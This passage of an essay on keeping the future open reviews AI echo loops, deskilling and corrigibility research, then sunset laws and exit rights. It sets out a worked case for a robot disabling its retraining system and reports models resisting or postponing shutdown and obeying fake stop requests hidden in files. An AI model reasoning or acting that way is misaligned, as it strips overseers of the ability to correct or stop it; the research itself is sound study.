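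In one mathematical model, *n* people and one AI try to estimate some quantity. Each person keeps making observations that are noisy but right on average. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and announces the result. Each person gives that result a weight λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source and don't realise that its answer already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion again and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

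Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

*n* · λ₁ · λ₂

If this factor is below 1, the echoes die away and every observation ends up with the same weight, so the errors average out. Above 1, the echoes grow. At 1.1, an observation made at the start eventually counts about 117 times as much as one made 50 trips later. Chance errors in the first few observations then determine what everyone believes, and the group has no chance of settling on the truth. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the factor above 1.

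A large population doesn't necessarily pass this threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust a group's members less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. An AI that could recognise and discount its own influence on what people told it would not produce the echo.

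Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each began with an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On each of the four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it isn't strong evidence about people, because the participants were instructed to trust the authority, received no new evidence and shared the quirks of a single model.

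Qiu and colleagues' third piece of evidence comes from 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They sorted the ideas in the users' messages into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups further down. To score diversity, they chose two concepts at random and measured the size of the smallest group containing both. Identical concepts score 0 and unrelated ones score 1. In a tree of a million concepts, a typical shared group of a thousand would score 0.5.

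Qiu and colleagues focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The hypothesis predicts this if newer versions have learned from people whom earlier ones influenced. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the switches, but only two were statistically significant.

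They call these results preliminary, since something else may have changed on the same dates. The data also record what people typed, which may differ from what they believe. For example, someone who finds that a chatbot is good at tax forms may stop asking it about religion and still be just as religious.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than other students' essays. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) asked more than 800 people for new uses for everyday objects. Those who saw many AI-written examples produced a more varied set of ideas as a group, though the ideas were no more creative.

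AI may also affect wording and ideas differently. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that AI polishing made people's wording more alike, while interacting in their native language kept their ideas more varied. When language models played different people, their metaphors were less varied than those of any human group. So a company that replaced a customer panel with simulated customers would probably get a narrower range of suggestions.

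These experiments test only half of the loop, the influence of models on people. Even a small effect could matter if repeated through many generations of models, but a single session can't show whether it would grow or fade.

### Deciding what later minds will want

So far, the narrowing has been a side effect, but people might also do it on purpose. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. New generations might then no longer bring the changes in values that helped end past regimes.

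He also expects that people will be able to rewrite their own minds, which he calls *strong self-modification*. A religious zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain of their faith, and a political extremist could make their loyalty to a party irrevocable. He isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to be worth preparing for.

Such certainty would be an absorbing state, meaning that no one who entered it would leave, so even a low yearly rate of entry would add up. If 1% of those who were still open-minded fixed their beliefs each year, half the population would have fixed beliefs after 69 years. Children would slow this down if they were open-minded, but not if their parents designed them to share the family's certainty. People could fix on many different beliefs, so the society might look diverse even though hardly anyone in it could be persuaded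 to change their mind.

The test for adaptive preferences would also fail for designed minds. Sen's widows might have judged their health differently after a few years of better food and medical care. But a being designed to enjoy obedience could try freedom for as long as it liked and still prefer to obey. Its choice would be sincere, but an observer could learn from it only what the designers had wanted.

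C. S. Lewis made a similar argument in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A generation that could shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, however advanced their tools. He imagined a small class of "Conditioners" who decide what kind of conscience everyone else will have. He compared older teachers, who passed on values they themselves lived by, to adult birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

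People can steer their long-term future without a ruling class. Many groups with different values could learn to foresee harmful trends, such as an arms race, and agree to prevent them while leaving most decisions to individuals. A democracy with well-informed voters could do this. It could also leave room for new moral ideas, as long as people understood and accepted them before the ideas became powerful. Such steering requires some influence over how people affect one another, but not precise control over what later generations think.

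This is a good answer to Lewis's fear of a small elite, but it doesn't fully answer his worry about descendants. A whole generation could vote, freely and unanimously, to design children who would never question its values. The children would have had no say, even though no elite of Conditioners was involved. Lewis compares good teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, which suggests a further requirement that successors be able to arrive at values their teachers did not intend.

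### What practice and exposure can restore

A short disruption can overcome status quo bias. In February 2014 a two-day strike closed many London Underground stations, and commuters had to find other routes. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about 5% of them kept using their new route afterwards, although they could have taken it before the strike.

Exposure can also change what people hope for. India reserves the leadership of some village councils for women, and West Bengal chose those villages at random. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2012 that where women had led for two terms, the gap between parents' ambitions for their sons and for their daughters was about a quarter smaller than elsewhere, and the gap between teenage boys' and girls' own ambitions was about a third smaller.

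Doctors' attention may recover too. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among the less experienced, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but the difference between the first and last figures disappeared after adjustment for the patients' characteristics. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so both studies could be right if the lapse wears off once doctors stop using the software.

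The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A slow recovery would also do little to help a hospital on the day its software failed. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that there is no established remedy for deskilling.

Firmly held beliefs can also shift, sometimes with AI's help. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people discuss with GPT-4 a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A model can therefore weaken a false belief as well as reinforce one, depending on what its operators ask it to do.

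Much less is known about the effects of long-term AI use. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and Contractor and Reyes after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial by André Barcaui in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. None of these trials followed people through years of daily use, or gave those who had fallen behind a chance to catch up. They also can't show what would happen to people who learn a profession with AI from the start and so have no earlier skill to recover.

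No one has interrupted the loop between a real model and its users to see whether the users' ideas become more varied again. No one can test unshakeable certainty until someone finds a way to produce it, and if the method worked, the people it was tested on would not want the change reversed.

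## Keeping goals open to revision

Anything that pursues a goal, whether an AI system, a charity or a ministry, has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it judges a proposed new goal by the one it already has.

### A robot that counts parcels

Take a delivery robot whose only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. Its operators think it drives too fast, and there is an even chance that they will retrain it tomorrow to care about pedestrians as well, which would slow it down. The robot can leave them free to do this, or spend part of today disabling the retraining system:

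- Leave the retraining system alone
  - The operators don't retrain it (50%): 100 parcels
  - The operators retrain it (50%): 40 parcels
- Disable the retraining system
  - Nobody can retrain it (100%): 95 parcels

Leaving the system alone yields 70 parcels on average, while disabling it yields 95. Disabling is better whenever the chance of retraining is above 5/60, or about 8%. This holds even if the robot has no fear of change or wish to survive. The same calculation applies to shutdown, with 0 in place of 40.

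Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons why people may need to change an AI system's goal: they specified it badly, the system learned something other than what they specified, or they changed their minds. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's readiness to let authorised people correct, retrain or shut it down. (Heitzig and Potham expect some of it to follow from their measure of human power.)

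The obvious ways to make an agent accept shutdown or retraining tend to backfire. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a nearby button disables these requests. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, its best plan is to press the button first. If they reward it for accepting, its best plan is to keep crossing the square until a request comes. The parcel robot's operators could offer it a bonus worth exactly 60 parcels for accepting retraining, which would make it indifferent to being retrained. With a larger bonus, it would have a reason to drive badly to get retrained.

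### Does every goal resist change?

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that supporters of this idea must add strong assumptions before it can show that dangerous AI systems would be hard to shut down.

An AI system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and showing that self-preservation helps with one of them doesn't show that it helps with all of them together. The argument about self-preservation also matters most when people try to stop a system that is about to cause an existential catastrophe, but a catastrophe would ruin most goals too, including one as simple as delivering parcels to people.

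A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Suppose the operators urgently ask the parcel robot to accept retraining, and the request convinces it that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which 1,000 parcels would be lost. Disabling the retraining system is then worth 95 − 100 = −5, and accepting is worth 40.

Thorstad also disputes a theorem in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). The theorem concerns an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, and assumes that all goals that would have done equally well in training are equally likely. If the agent can either shut down or keep returning to any of nine other states, shutdown is best under at most one goal in ten. Thorstad replies that training does affect behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden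 snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to the earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

These are good reasons to test for resistance instead of assuming it. But Thorstad's argument is strongest for emphatic warnings of catastrophe, and most corrections don't come with such warnings. The parcel robot's operators want it to drive a little more slowly. The robot could understand them perfectly, foresee no disaster and still score the change as a loss of 60 parcels.

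### A robot unsure of its goal

One remedy is to build a system that tries to do what a person wants without being sure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with a robot that has three choices. It can act at once, which is worth *U* to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know *U*. Its incentive to wait is

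Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either. The reasoning is the same as for the town that gained by studying its valley before building, with the person's decision taking the place of the study.

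Suppose the robot's action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and is otherwise worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting for a decision from a person who never errs is worth 7. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6. At 30% it is worth 4, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot waits only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that acting would be a mistake.

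| Robot's confidence that the action is good | It stops waiting if the person's error rate is above |
|---|---|
| 70% | 30% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

A robot that is certain of the goal therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the goal. But the robot becomes less uncertain as it learns what people want, so this protection may weaken as it gets better at its job. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out, as the original paper did, that a robot that can learn what people want in some other way may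 prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

The basic game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

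| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and stop it on the old one, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an assistant that exactly shares the aims of a perfectly rational user bypasses that user half the time. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer less.

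All these results apply to a system that is already trying to serve the person, and Hudson points out that nobody has solved the problem of building one.

### Caring about conduct

A system may care how it behaves as well as what results. Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat it, but would also rather obey than disobey. If the operators have definitely decided to retrain the parcel robot, accepting is worth 40 parcels and blocking is worth 95. The robot will accept if it counts defying them as a loss of more than 55 parcels.

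A fixed weight like this fails when the stakes rise. If the robot stood to lose 10,000 parcels, a weight of 55 would make no difference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore ranks the system's values in strict order, with deference to people, access to the off switch and truthfulness above the task. The system compares options by task reward only when they tie on every higher-ranked value, so no number of parcels can outweigh obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

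Strict ranking assumes that such ties happen, but almost everything a robot does might slightly change the chance that its switch works. A robot that took the ranking literally would therefore spend all its time guarding the switch. Designers would have to ignore effects below some threshold, and small effects might then add up unnoticed. Training may also teach the system something slightly different from the intended ranking.

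Hudson's own proposal changes what the system gets rewarded for. The designers first let the system refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking one. They then reward each action with what it would have earned under the old goal if the system had refused, and add a small bonus δ for accepting. The reward comes when the system chooses, so it has no reason to care what happens to its goal afterwards. For the parcel robot, this gives:

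| Action | Value under the old goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally, refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Work normally, accept updates | 70 | 100 + δ |
| Disable the retraining system first, refuse updates | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the retraining system first, accept updates | 95 | 95 + δ |

The best choice is now to work normally and accept updates. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't value its own survival, and found the intended behaviour in gridworlds. Hudson tested the idea in language models only through instructions in the prompt, which made the models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. The method needs accurate predictions of reward, and disrupting an update has to leave the system at least slightly worse off. The robot also plans as if no update will ever take effect, so it has no reason to leave its work in good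 order for a successor with a different goal.

### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. The agent can prefer, for example, more parcels to fewer when two lives are the same length. When the lengths differ, it chooses at random.

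Such preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two envelopes of cash will choose whichever one gets an extra pound. But someone who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be unable to choose when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Incomplete preferences therefore avoid the problem with the bonus of 60 parcels, where the slightest change made the robot prefer one option over the other.

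With some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent will choose the option *X* with the highest value of

Σ *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ)

where *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) is how good *X* would be if shutdown came at time *i*. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the chance of shutdown at that time. This one leaves the chances out, so it gains nothing by changing them, and any effort it spends on resisting shutdown is wasted.

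Ignoring those chances also makes the agent reckless. In Thornley's own example, an agent that makes money for its user can work or steal:

| | Total if switched off early | Total if switched off late | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

Stealing leaves the agent a dollar better off whenever shutdown comes, so it steals. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to count theft as a loss, as many times as they need to. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who stops paying tax because they will be richer that way, whether or not they go to prison. In a simple grid where pressing a button gives the agent longer to collect coins, it presses the button only half the time, however many more coins it could collect. Thornley expects that in real use, every option will leave some chance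 of a run of any length. The agent would then choose predictably, but it would still ignore how likely a long run was.

Hudson objects that the agent gives a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as much weight as a near-certainty. Thornley's condition, POST, also covers shutdown, not goal revision. If operators change an agent's goal while it is running, the agent may run for just as long but do worse by its present goal, and POST allows it to prefer that the goal stay the same. To avoid this, operators would need to switch the agent off before changing its goal.

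In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a method of training for POST that reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length. They trained two language models with 8 billion parameters each, then gave them 500 new problems in which a model could accept a lower score for any given shutdown time to make a late shutdown more likely. This trade raised the model's expected score. The average probability of making it fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. That is a large improvement on problems unlike those in training, but an agent that followed the theory would never make the trade. The training also made one of the models reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every shutdown time. In a discussion of the work, one team member accepted that POST alone doesn't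 stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown.

### Shutdown as the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes, a system that shuts itself down at the first opportunity is fairly safe but not very useful, so Conitzer makes the off switch hard to reach. The system runs inside two barriers, with the switch between them. The inner barrier is just weak enough that any worrying ability would get the system through it, and the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. The system does its work while it can't reach the switch, and turns itself off if it becomes too capable. For example, designers worried about the system gaining free access to the internet can set up a web page that switches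 it off as soon as it visits.

Conitzer shows that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions held, and explains how each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| For every dangerous ability, a weaker version is enough to reach the switch | The designers overlook an ability |
| Developers finish testing a system at that weaker level before they try a more powerful one | Abilities jump in a single step |
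| The system uses the switch immediately | Training gives it a different goal, or it delays in order to finish its other work |
| Developers then stop building stronger systems | They make the switch harder to reach and carry on |

The last assumption may be the least realistic, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be under pressure to strengthen the inner barrier. Conitzer also worries that a system people have relied on for years could finally work out how to turn itself off. Even if the design worked, it would only stop systems that are too capable. The parcel robot isn't clever enough to reach the switch, so it would go on driving too fast.

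### Stopping and redirecting real models

Shutdown experiments give some idea of how current models behave. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to carry on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models no longer resisted at all once the instructions explained how to shut down, which suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions.

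Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed one source of confusion by letting models check whether a request really came from their operator. They inserted six kinds of stop request at ten points in recorded programming sessions, and ran 63,000 tests on seven current models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of session. The highest failure rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, giving their unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown on the grounds that it hadn't yet submitted a completed repair.

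Models failed much more often when they could not check. On one set of tasks, Qwen failed 47.5% of the time without the ability to check, and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed 23% of the time without it and 0% with it. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. If a model obeys anyone who tells it to stop, its operators can correct it but strangers can also interfere with it, so corrigibility depends on knowing who is authorised.

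These tests were about stopping, and much less is known about whether training makes a model's goals harder to change. Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, propose that as AI systems become more capable, they will pass through a phase in which their goals and habits settle and start to resist outside influence. They trained four models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to take on the character of a cautious scientist, and repeatedly measured how consistently each one refused when given different prompts designed to sway it.

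The character set in quickly but didn't always last. One model's consistency score rose from 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then fell back to about 47% by step 75. Another's rose from 17% to over 80%, partly because it was adding more disclaimers. In the smallest model, refusals peaked, collapsed and partly recovered. The score is also a poor measure of resistance, since a model that never refused anything would score 100%. Amaral and Aschheim predict that reversing a settled character will take more and more retraining and damage the model's other abilities, but they didn't test this. In earlier work they cite, hidden behaviours survived safety training in some models, while the default character of others was easy to overwrite. In some training experiments, models have also acted to preserve their existing values.

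Developers don't yet know whether a model will stay easy to redirect. They could find out by trying to reverse a trained habit at several stages and recording how much training each reversal takes. Keeping the old weights would let them return to an earlier model, but it wouldn't make the newer one easier to change.

### Laws that expire

Institutions resist new goals too, partly because their staff and beneficiaries depend on the old ones. An unamendable clause rules out such a change altogether. A *sunset clause*, by contrast, makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. A *reauthorisation clause* is similar but usually covers only the permission to fund a programme.

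Suppose passing or repealing a law requires the agreement of two chambers, and ten years after a law passes, each chamber has a 60% chance of still supporting it, independently of the other. An ordinary law survives unless both chambers want to repeal it, so it has a 1 − 0.4², or 84%, chance of surviving. A law with a sunset clause survives only if both chambers vote to keep it, which has a 36% chance. The clause makes the law much easier to end, but it also lets one chamber end a law that the other still wants.

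In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation can't bind the next, and he calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Enforcing a law for longer than 19 years, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right". He didn't think the power to repeal a law was enough, because factions, bribery and unfair representation could all prevent repeal.

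Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living can fairly inherit the debts that paid for those improvements. He also feared that each expiry would leave a gap with no government, and thought that people who don't repeal a law have tacitly accepted it. Jefferson's expiry period depends on how long people live. It would be around 30 years in a rich country today. In a society whose members never aged, laws would never expire, although such a society might most need them to.

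The record of expiring laws is mixed. Beginning in 1976, American states passed laws that set dates for abolishing some of their agencies unless legislators renewed them, and 36 states eventually had such laws. In 1982 the campaign group Common Cause examined about 1,500 reviews and found that legislators had closed roughly one agency in five, changed about a third, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change. Many of the closed agencies were minor boards. By 1990 about a third of the states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, often because the reviews took so much time. Texas kept its system and has abolished about 40 agencies outright. It has a permanent commission with its own staff that studies each agency before the vote.

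The United States Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisations expire. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress provided $516 billion in 2024 for activities with expired authorisations, including veterans' health care, whose authorisation had lapsed in 1998. Cutting off veterans' care would have been far worse than ignoring the deadline, so the deadline put little pressure on anyone to review the programme.

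An expiry date guaranteed repeated votes on one US surveillance power, but most legislators had little reason to change their votes until they learned how the government was using it. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the rest. One of the extended powers let investigators demand business records, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Congress let the power lapse in 2020.

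### Intelsat's temporary rules

Countries can also agree at the outset to renegotiate later. In 1964, eleven countries set up Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology, and its company Comsat managed the system and began with 61% of the ownership and votes. Other governments accepted this partly because the agreements were explicitly interim. The agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, followed by a conference.

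The conference opened that year, and the countries signed the permanent agreements in 1971, which took effect in 1973. Each country's ownership share now depended on its use of the system, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and management passed gradually from Comsat to an international staff. The strongest member gave up its majority under terms that it had agreed, nine years earlier, to discuss.

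The interim rules had no sunset clause and stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. This kept satellites working while the talks overran, but it also meant the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to settle. It probably gave way because it wanted a single global system, which increasingly depended on other countries' traffic and money. A country that no longer needed its partners would have had less reason to keep such a promise, and the owner of a very powerful AI system might be in that position.

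### Decisions that people can take back

Companies are starting to write similar limits for their AI systems. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft would not let models use unfinished work as an excuse, as some did in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. Microsoft planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

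Two months later, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

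Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

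Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, because the passenger can choose another driver for the next journey. It is less clear for a city that hands over its benefit payments to an AI, then its planning decisions and then its policing, each as a separate task. The council would be delegating as long as it could take each task back, but otherwise the AI would be governing the city, even though nobody had voted for that.

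## Making exit possible

People who can't change an arrangement from within may still be able to leave it. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (*exit*), or stay and complain in the hope of improving things (*voice*). According to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, Hirschman had himself fled Germany in the spring of 1933, aged 17, when the Nazis took power.

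### When leaving weakens those who stay

Hirschman's book began with a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient even though lorries were taking their freight. Economists would expect competition to force an improvement. He argued that the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to worry about complaints or lost customers.

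The same thing can happen in a school. Suppose 30 of its 100 families care enough about bad teaching to complain, and the head will act if at least 25 do. A private school then opens nearby and takes ten of the 30. The 20 who remain are too few to make the head act. The ten who left are better off, but the other 90 families are worse off than if nobody had been able to leave.

Departures can also push leaders to improve. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman compared Ireland and East Germany, which both lost many people in the 1950s. East Germany responded by building the Berlin Wall. In Ireland, emigration reached 15 people per thousand a year. The Irish had long thought of emigration as a safety valve, but they came to see it as a threat to the country's survival, and in 1958 the government adopted an economic plan meant to give people a reason to stay. Emigration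 fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much was due to the plan and how much to Britain's weakening economy.

Exit doesn't always weaken voice, either. In 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and crowds in Leipzig began to chant that they were staying. Hirschman concluded a few years later that the departures had encouraged the protests.

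*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. The school fits that middle case, since the families who could afford the fees left and the others couldn't.

### What makes an exit usable

Hirschman's word covers any departure, including a refugee's. An exit that works as a safeguard has to meet stricter conditions.

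| What people need | How they might lack it |
|---|---|
| A right to leave | Guards stop them at the border |
| Somewhere to go | One owner controls every employer in town |
| Knowledge of it | They have never heard that a rival pays more |
| A bearable cost | They owe a recruiter a year's wages |
| Belongings or data they can take along | Their pension lapses if they resign |
| Safety from retaliation | The ruler punishes relatives who stay behind |

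People can't leave if any one of the six is missing. If each independently had a 90% chance of being in place, people could leave only 53% of the time.

A legal right to leave is worth nothing to someone who would lose by using it. Leaving pays only if

yearly gain × number of years that count > cost of switching

Suppose the city that automated its benefit payments has a legal right to change supplier, and a rival would save it £200,000 a year. Moving would cost £900,000, made up of a £50,000 transfer fee to the old supplier and £850,000 to rewrite and test software and retrain staff. If the council plans four years ahead, it expects to save £800,000, which is less than the cost of moving, so it stays. Even if a new law abolished the transfer fee, moving would cost £850,000, and the council would stay.

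A supplier that knows these figures can charge £225,000 a year more than its rival before the council has any reason to leave. Removing the fee would lower this limit only to £212,500. Planning further ahead would make more difference, because a council that counted five years of savings would gain £100,000 by switching, even after paying the fee.

### Britain and Article 50

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since December 2009, gives every member state a right to leave. The state decides under its own constitutional rules and then gives notice. EU law stops applying to it when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is no agreement, two years after the notice. Extending that deadline requires the consent of the departing state and all the other governments.

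| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2016 | British voters chose to leave, by 52% to 48% |
| 29 March 2017 | Britain gave notice, which started the two years |
| November 2018 | Britain and the EU agreed on a withdrawal treaty |
| January to March 2019 | The House of Commons rejected it three times |
| March to October 2019 | EU leaders extended the deadline three times |
| 31 January 2020 | Britain left under a revised treaty, but kept following most EU rules |
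| 24 December 2020 | The two sides agreed on a trade deal |
| 31 December 2020 | The transition ended |

Britain's right to leave the EU was strong, because no other country could veto its departure. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain could also cancel its notice without anyone's permission and stay on its existing terms. That option ended on the day Britain left. To rejoin, Britain would have to apply like any other country, and every member would have to agree.

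Britain's main difficulty in leaving the EU was arranging what would replace membership. Article 50 covers departure but includes little about what follows, and the EU insisted on settling the terms of withdrawal before it would negotiate on trade. Voters in 2016 were therefore comparing an arrangement they knew with several that nobody had yet negotiated, and businesses learned the new trading rules a week before they took effect. The deadline also put more pressure on Britain than on the EU. If it had passed without a deal, Britain would have lost its trading terms with the buyers of over 40% of its exports, while the EU depended much less on British customers.

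Some effects of leaving the EU couldn't be known in advance. In 2018 the Treasury estimated that settling Britain's existing commitments to the EU would cost £35–39 billion, but the effects on the border between Northern Ireland and the Republic were harder to estimate. It was about to become a border of the EU's market, and both sides wanted to keep it open to protect the peace settlement. They agreed to check some goods travelling between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom instead, and had to renegotiate the details in 2023. The withdrawal treaty was better at preserving what people already had, since it protected the right of millions of EU citizens in Britain, and of Britons in the EU, to stay where they lived.

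When a country leaves a union, it can become harder for its citizens to leave the country. Before 2020, any Briton who disliked the country's direction could move to Spain or Poland and work there without asking permission. Britain's departure from the European Union ended that right, even for the 48% who had voted to stay and for people in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where most voters had chosen to stay.

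### Changing cloud providers

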